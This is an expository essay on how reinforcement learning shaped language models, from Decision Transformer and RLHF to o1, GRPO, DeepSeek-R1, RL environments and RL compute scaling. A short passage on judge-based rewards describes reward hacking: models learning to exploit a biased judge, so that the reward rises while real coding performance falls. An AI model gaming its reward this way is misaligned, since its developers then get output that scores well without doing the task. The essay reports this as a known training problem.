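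R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here, s is the situation, a is the action the player took, and R is the return-to-go, the total reward from then until the end of the game. If a player scored 1 point early on and 2 more later, R is 3 at the start, 2 after the first point and 0 after the rest. A transformer learns to predict each action from what came before it. To play a game, the user sets the first R to the score they want, say 5. When the program earns a point, it lowers R to 4 and predicts the next action. The method needs no Bellman equation, because a high R leads the transformer to predict good actions, just as a polished opening leads a language model to continue with polished prose.

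The Atari test used 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had collected while learning each game. In the results below, random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. CQL was the strongest conventional method. Plain imitation used the same network without the return-to-go.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
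| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On a set of simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is expert level, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain imitation 46.4. These are good results for such a simple method, though it failed on Qbert. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best attempts in the data, such as the top 10%. Where data was plentiful, this could match or beat the other offline methods. So some of Decision Transformer's success may come from picking out good attempts and copying them.

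Copying recorded behavior makes it hard to combine the best parts of different attempts. Suppose one recorded player starts well and then gets lost, and another starts badly but finishes well from the same point. A method based on the Bellman equation can join the good start to the good finish because it learns the value of that shared point. Decision Transformer's training data contains no example of the good start leading to a high score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem of "trajectory stitching" the method's central limitation. Luck is another difficulty. In records of people's finances, the highest returns might belong to lottery winners, so a model asked for a very high return could learn to buy lottery tickets.

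Researchers are still developing the method for offline problems. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that only the latest return-to-go matters for choosing an action, and that feeding in all the earlier ones can worsen results.

DeepMind applied prediction to a much wider range of tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single transformer called Gato on 604 tasks, such as playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a real robot arm, captioning images and chatting. They converted everything into tokens, including button presses and the forces on the robot's joints, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. At the start of a task, Gato usually saw part of a successful demonstration, much like a GPT-3 prompt. They limited it to 1.2 billion weights so that it could control a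 robot in real time.

Gato got more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, counting random play as zero. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. This was an advance on DQN and AlphaZero, which needed a new network for every game. But almost all of the simulated control data came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL), and Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. In that sense Gato was a distillation of many RL agents, and on Atari those agents still beat it. It showed that one predictive model can store many skills, but not that a model can discover them through prediction.

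Later generalist agents often brought reinforcement learning back. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent for robots, games and computer interfaces built on a language model that can also process images. After supervised fine-tuning, GEA was capable but rarely recovered well from its mistakes. Successful examples contain few mistakes, so training on them teaches an agent little about recovery. GEA's developers then added online reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and learns from the results. *OmniActor* (2025) lists GEA and NaviMaster, another agent trained with reinforcement learning, among the newer generalist systems.

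### "Reward is enough" and its critics

Leading reinforcement learning researchers still aimed for general AI. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton were among its four authors. Hongzheng Wang's review slides summarize the hypothesis: an agent that learns by trial and error to maximize reward could learn most or all of these abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence. Powerful reinforcement learning agents could therefore be a solution to general AI.

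For example, a robot might be rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean. To do this very well, it would have to recognize dishes, remember where they go, and perhaps talk to the people who use them. It wouldn't need a separate objective for vision, memory or language, because each of these abilities would help it earn the one reward.

The most common objection is that the hypothesis explains too much. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes Silver and colleagues for offering no specific evidence. If every useful ability counts as something reward could have produced, it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the hypothesis.

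*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a more technical criticism of Silver and colleagues' assumption that a single number can express all of an agent's goals, for example as a weighted sum. A robot that gets points for speed and loses points for injuring people will accept some risk of injury if the gain in speed is large enough. The paper proposes keeping such goals separate. The debate continued in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which cites a proof by Miura that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than a single number can. It also concedes that having several drives isn't enough to defeat the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can often combine them into one score.

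The hypothesis is about what would be enough for general AI, given a rich environment and perhaps a great deal of time, and neither side was really arguing about GPT-3's results. Those results were evidence of what was improving fastest. A robot might learn language from being rewarded for a clean kitchen, but by 2021 predicting text was plainly a much quicker way to get a computer to use language. The success of language models therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but makes it less useful as a guide to what to build first.

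### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning entered mainstream language models through a method for learning from human preferences, which researchers had developed in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 was trained to predict web text, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks. OpenAI first hired people to write good answers and used those answers for supervised fine-tuning. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt.

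A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same curve Epoch AI uses for the ECI. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

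In the last stage, the language model wrote answers and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective was

J = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty for that answer is 4.6β. OpenAI needed the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like. It learned from answers close to the starting model's, so it can badly misjudge strange ones, and without the penalty reinforcement learning would seek out those misjudgments.

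Under this formula, the best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the reward model scores B two points higher. B's probability rises to 45% if β is 1, and to 86% if β is 0.5. An answer that had zero probability in the starting model would stay at zero, so RLHF moves probability between answers that were already possible. It may still add ability in practice, since most people would call it a new ability if an answer went from one chance in a million to one in two.

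OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, and its human raters preferred it to GPT-3 at every size. At the largest size, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights.

The small model was better at inferring what the user wanted and providing it. It is unlikely to have contained more knowledge than the large one, since Brown and colleagues had found that TriviaQA scores rise smoothly with model size, and a few tens of thousands of training prompts can't contain much of what a model 100 times larger has learned. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took only about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

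In OpenAI's first attempts, RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tests, and the team fixed most of this by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. RLHF became the normal way to build a chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 researchers introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model and without having the model generate answers to be scored during training. This method is close to supervised learning, and it could replace reinforcement learning, at least for training models on human preferences.

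### What RLHF added to ability

OpenAI tested this directly with its next major model, GPT-4, by giving the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the base model and to the version after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's capability.

The average hides some larger differences:

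| Exam (multiple-choice parts) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The chemistry exam has 60 questions, so the gap of nearly 12 points amounts to seven questions. The table is not good evidence that RLHF improves chemistry scores and lowers art history scores.

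The comparison is good evidence that RLHF gave GPT-4 little extra knowledge. It is weaker evidence about ability in general, because multiple-choice questions suit a base model. OpenAI left out the written-answer questions because the way it collected those answers probably favoured the model that could follow instructions. But following instructions is a large part of the ability people want from a model when they ask for an essay or a working program. The result also covers only rewards based on human preferences. From September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models showed much larger gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

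Two months after the GPT-4 report, *LIMA* (2023) took the argument further with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is true, a small set of good examples should be enough for the later training. The LIMA team, mostly at Meta, collected 1,000 prompts and answers, partly from online question-and-answer forums and partly written by hand. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on these without reinforcement learning.

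On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. This is impressive for 1,000 training examples, though people still preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time. GPT-4 was a stronger model to begin with, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from RLHF.

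People comparing two answers can also prefer the wrong one, since a fluent answer can look right when it isn't. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) therefore compares models on questions with definite answers. One version of Llama 3 8B was trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics problems or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The versions with task-specific training did far better.

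That result counts against the idea that later training teaches only style, but not against prediction, because the task-specific versions also learned by imitating examples. The model may have learned from the 1,000 problems to write out its steps and use what it already knew from pretraining, rather than learning mathematics from scratch. The two are hard to tell apart when the only measure is a test score.

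## September 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

LIMA learned to answer questions by imitating 1,000 good answers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which was instead trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training mainly rewarded correct answers, whereas RLHF had rewarded answers that people would like.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

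Researchers already knew that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often gets them to do it. But a model trained only to predict text writes solutions like those it has read, and published solutions seldom include the author's failed attempts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), RL taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

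OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US high-school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

o1's gains over GPT-4o were very large in mathematics but small on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge and where GPT-4o's score left less room for improvement. People preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

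OpenAI ran o1 at its highest inference-compute setting, so the table's results reflect both RL and longer answers. Extra compute alone helped GPT-4o little. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer per problem. GPT-4o started each answer from scratch, whereas o1 had learned to build on earlier steps within an answer.

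OpenAI did not disclose the reward it used. Yann Dubois, a co-leader of one of its post-training teams, later gave a partial answer in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had optimized o1-preview, and even its successor o3, mainly for verifiable rewards, as in mathematics problems and coding competitions.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also from OpenAI, follows the improvement in more detail. OpenAI's team simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended:

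| System | Codeforces rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% of competitors |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra RL on programming) | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8% |

OpenAI gave o1 extra RL to build o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A selection procedure designed by people then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and picked 50 programs to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field, while picking 50 programs at random would have averaged 156. On Codeforces, a programming contest site,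 the extra RL added 134 points to o1's rating, and selection procedures designed by people added another 407.

OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the team submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking that people designed for o1-ioi. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared that program's outputs with those of the fast one.

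The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI attributed o3's lead over o1 to more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI (2025) describes a tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning per answer, so the extra reasoning probably contributed too.

### GRPO on one problem

OpenAI kept its algorithm secret, but DeepSeek soon published one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), that produced similar scores. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which they posted in January and revised for the journal *Nature*. The *Nature* supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also describes it.

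Take the question of how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The standard method is to write 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5¹, add one to each exponent, and multiply, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Suppose the model makes four attempts:

1. It multiplies the exponents without adding one, and answers 6.
2. It makes the same mistake and gets 6, but then tests the rule on 12, which is 2² × 3¹. The rule gives 2, but 12 has six divisors. The model corrects the rule and answers 24.
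3. It lists the divisors by hand, misses two, and answers 22.
4. It factors 360 wrongly as 2² × 3² × 5¹, and answers 18.

A program compares each final answer with 24 and gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

which is +1.73 for the second attempt and −0.58 for each of the others.

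An attempt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training raises or lowers it by changing those. Every token in the second attempt gets a push of +1.73, and every token in the other three gets a push of −0.58. The opening shared by the first two attempts, including the mistake, gets both pushes and becomes more likely overall. After the 6, where the two attempts diverge, ending with "so the answer is 6" becomes less likely and testing the rule on a smaller number becomes more likely. On other problems, attempts that avoid the mistake should succeed more often, so training gradually discourages the mistake as well. A reward for the final answer alone can therefore teach a model to check its work.

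If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If the model solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups that size contain both successes and failures. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes, and harder ones as it improves. A success also gets a larger advantage when it is rare. It gets 3.9 if it is the only one in a group of 16, but only 1 if half the group succeeds.

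The full objective, averaged over the group, is

J = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a set range, so an attempt that has already become much more likely gets no further credit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, like the drift penalty in RLHF. DeepSeek kept this penalty weak by setting β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could end up very far from where it started.

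The usual algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. That prediction is hard when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's results, so GRPO's main advantage was that it was simpler and needed less compute.

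### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues suspected that imitating people would hold the model back, because human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

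The RL data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Programs rewarded correct attempts, checking them by comparing answers with a reference or running code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering but no advice on how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

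Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in the MATH test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. An intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through an algebra problem.

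Here is how R1-Zero compares with its base, with V3 (DeepSeek's ordinary chatbot built on the same base) and with the finished R1:

| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | – | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 64.4% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1% | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
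| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6% | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (writing and open questions) | – | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero became excellent at the tasks its reward measured but poor at much else. It followed instructions worse than the base model did, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought, then applied RL. For the third stage, it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them correct reasoning from the RL stage. This fine-tuning alone brought the model to 78.1% on AIME. The fourth stage was another round of RL. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train much smaller models.

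The AIME scores don't seem to come from memorized answers. DeepSeek took its RL questions from contests held before 2023, and R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

It is harder to tell how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from RL. The base model's training data included many worked solutions and, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. They also tried RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, so it could not have learned its reasoning from o1. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. This supports the view that RL can produce such reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, though the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's. Two other small models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, hardly improved on AIME, and their answers grew longer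 but more repetitive.

DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's approach of searching through possible continuations with the help of a value network. But a language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a chess program does, and it was difficult to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. Rewarding individual steps of reasoning didn't work well either, because it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was correct.

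### From contest problems to agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs or clicking buttons. To train one, developers build an RL environment. This is software in which the agent can act, and it includes a starting situation, a task and a way to score the result. An environment might be a copy of a food-delivery site where the agent has to order two pizzas without onions. A program then checks the site's database for the right order.

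For coding, developers can turn past software changes into tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, was built automatically from 450,000 proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. A change became a task only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, and no working test broke. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and earns its reward by making the tests pass. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5% of the proposed changes. Other developers create more tasks by having a language model insert bugs into working code.

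More than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Some sell copies of websites for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of these to train its ChatGPT agent. Mechanize, another supplier, concentrates on software engineering. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen such companies. These are estimates by industry analysts, and the AI companies have disclosed less. OpenAI said it had used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search. DeepSeek trained its later model V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

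In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a sign of fast-growing demand, but Scale may not be typical. Kourabi and Patel report that several leading AI companies mostly stopped hiring Scale after Meta absorbed much of its business.

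Small improvements in the reliability of each step make an agent much more likely to complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. This may be one reason steady progress in 2025 felt sudden to users. Long tasks are also harder to learn from. In its simplest form, GRPO applies one reward at the end equally to everything the agent did, including any steps that made success less likely.

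### The same base model for 18 months

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They conclude that for 18 months, the gains in OpenAI's models came only from later training and more RL compute. If they are right, this would be some of the strongest evidence for RL's importance, because OpenAI's best models improved greatly without a new base model.

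They give no source for the claim, and their own article suggests that RL was not the only cause. They explain that OpenAI updates its models' knowledge through mid-training, which is still next-token prediction, and estimate that OpenAI uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this. By comparison, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion. The mid-training data can include records of what earlier models did during RL, so each method can contribute to the other. The newer models also used more inference compute. The article therefore supports the claim that OpenAI made great progress without a new pretraining run, but not that RL produced all of it.

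Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has said that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model. This statement comes from the developer, so it is better evidence of a company choosing to put its effort into RL than an outside report would be. Kourabi and Patel note that Cursor can train competitive models without a large lab's resources because its users provide useful data.

### Why mathematics and code came first

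A program can easily check a number or run a set of tests millions of times, and the result doesn't depend on how well the answer is written. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. It also did little RL on software engineering for R1, because running the tests took too long. R1 scored only 7 points more than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (49.2%), compared with a 41-point lead on AIME.

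Contest problems are also unusually well specified. As Dubois points out in The Transcript Desk's interview, the question usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a consultant first has to find the relevant information and work out what the client wants. Skill at contests therefore transfers only partly to such work. Dubois adds that AI developers are programmers, so they can spot mistakes in a model's code much more easily than in its legal advice.

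By 2024 base models could also solve some contest problems already, which gave RL the occasional successes it needs.

### Tasks without a checker in 2026

GRPO only requires a score that is higher for better attempts, so it can also be used on tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong. By 2026 developers were getting such scores from rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should contain, and from other language models acting as judges. According to Kourabi and Patel, AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and financial professionals to design tasks and help write the rubrics, and some start-ups are trying to have models write rubrics.

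If four answers to a medical question score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on a rubric, their advantages are −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39, and training proceeds as before. With a rubric, unlike a checker, the model can learn from a group in which no answer is fully correct. But if the scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so a meaningless difference in the judge's scores affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong in an evenly split group.

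A biased judge is worse, since the model can learn to exploit the bias, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, when DeepSeek used a learned model of helpfulness as the reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. For R1, it therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage. Language models judged short answers well when they had a reference answer, but Guo and colleagues found that this didn't extend well to long pieces of writing.

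Dubois said in The Transcript Desk's interview that OpenAI had nonetheless applied the algorithms it developed for verifiable rewards to messier work, and that models that judge other models' answers were critical to further progress. Dubois didn't explain how OpenAI computes the rewards. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work from 44 occupations, experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human professional's about 71% of the time, Kourabi and Patel report. This shows that models had improved well beyond contests, but not how much of the improvement came from RL.

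Another approach is to get the reward from physical experiments. Periodic Labs, a start-up, is building a laboratory to test a model's scientific ideas. Experimental results are much harder to game than a language model's grades, but a single biology experiment can cost thousands of dollars and take days, so a group of 16 attempts is a serious expense.

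## What reinforcement learning cost and how far it sped up progress

By early 2026, companies had released enough reasoning models for outsiders to test whether the pace of progress had really changed with o1. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 and found a clear speed-up on three of its four measures. It is harder to say how much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning (RL), partly because RL also made it worthwhile to use far more compute on each answer.

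### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

One of the four measures was the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another was the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long people take to do each of a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

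Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They ranged from a single straight line, which grows slowest, to a hyperbola, which grows fastest and reaches infinity on a definite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more score, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the rest of the data.

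Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best overall across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several gradually steepening curves fit individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The jump gives reasoning models a fixed lead, which the steeper line widens every year. Suppose ordinary models gain 7 points a year, while reasoning models start 5 points higher and gain 14. The reasoning models are 12 points ahead after one year and 26 after three. Only 5 of those 26 points come from the jump, and the rest depend on the faster pace continuing.

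Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their RL at such conditions. But only about a year of scores came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to RL. Progress in writing or legal advice may not have sped up as much.

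The test also can't separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute. Over the same few months, companies did more RL, had their models write long chains of thought, and used more compute per answer. Most models in the data have all of these features or none, so the scores can't show what effect any one of them would have had alone. The slower line also doesn't show what would have happened without RL, since companies probably put less effort into ordinary models once reasoning models were doing better.

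### Gains at the same pretraining loss

Another way to look for the effect of later training is to compare models with the same pretraining loss. In December 2026 Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal counterpart to the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
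| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. This fits Kourabi and Patel's unsourced claim that OpenAI built both on one base model. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points more without being a reasoning model. So better pretraining probably helped too, but by less than half as much as the changes that produced o3. Those changes included longer answers as well as RL.

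The same pattern appears at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model. The evaluation setups differed, so small differences in score between models may not mean much.

### The share of compute spent on RL

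The first reasoning models used little RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The model made about 5.3 million attempts during RL, so each attempt took about 68 seconds of one GPU's time, including both writing the answer and learning from it.

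Khatri and colleagues report that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 was followed by a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4, two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. That would make RL about half of Grok 4's training compute, compared with less than 4% for R1-Zero.

A chart in a launch video is much weaker evidence than a count of GPU-hours, and it may matter whether xAI measured chip time or calculations. In RL, chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training does. RL can therefore take half of the chip time while doing far less than half of the calculations. Grok 4 may also have been unusual. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were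 probably close to equal spending on RL and pretraining but had not quite reached it.

In the newest disclosure, from December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ calculations, about 300 times what GPT-3 needed, according to Radar Digital. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that this total includes RL. RL compute for most of those models was therefore also below 10²⁶, but its share of the total is unknown. Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

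Indirect evidence also suggests that RL has become expensive. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the full range of training after pretraining was quickly moving out of reach for researchers without large budgets. He compared this to the state of pretraining at the start of 2023.

### ScaleRL and the shape of the returns

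Pretraining had scaling laws from 2020, but companies were increasing RL compute without anything similar. Khatri and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law for RL. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar held-back problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct.

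They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as RL compute C grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The model reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000, 58% after 8,000 and 59% after 16,000. The last 8,000 GPU-hours add less than two points.

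The ceiling depends on the model, the training problems and the recipe, meaning the algorithm and its settings. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. So did using more problems in each training step. Calculating the model's final probabilities more precisely also helped, because the program that generated the answers and the one that trained the model on them were getting slightly different numbers. In one recipe, this change alone raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

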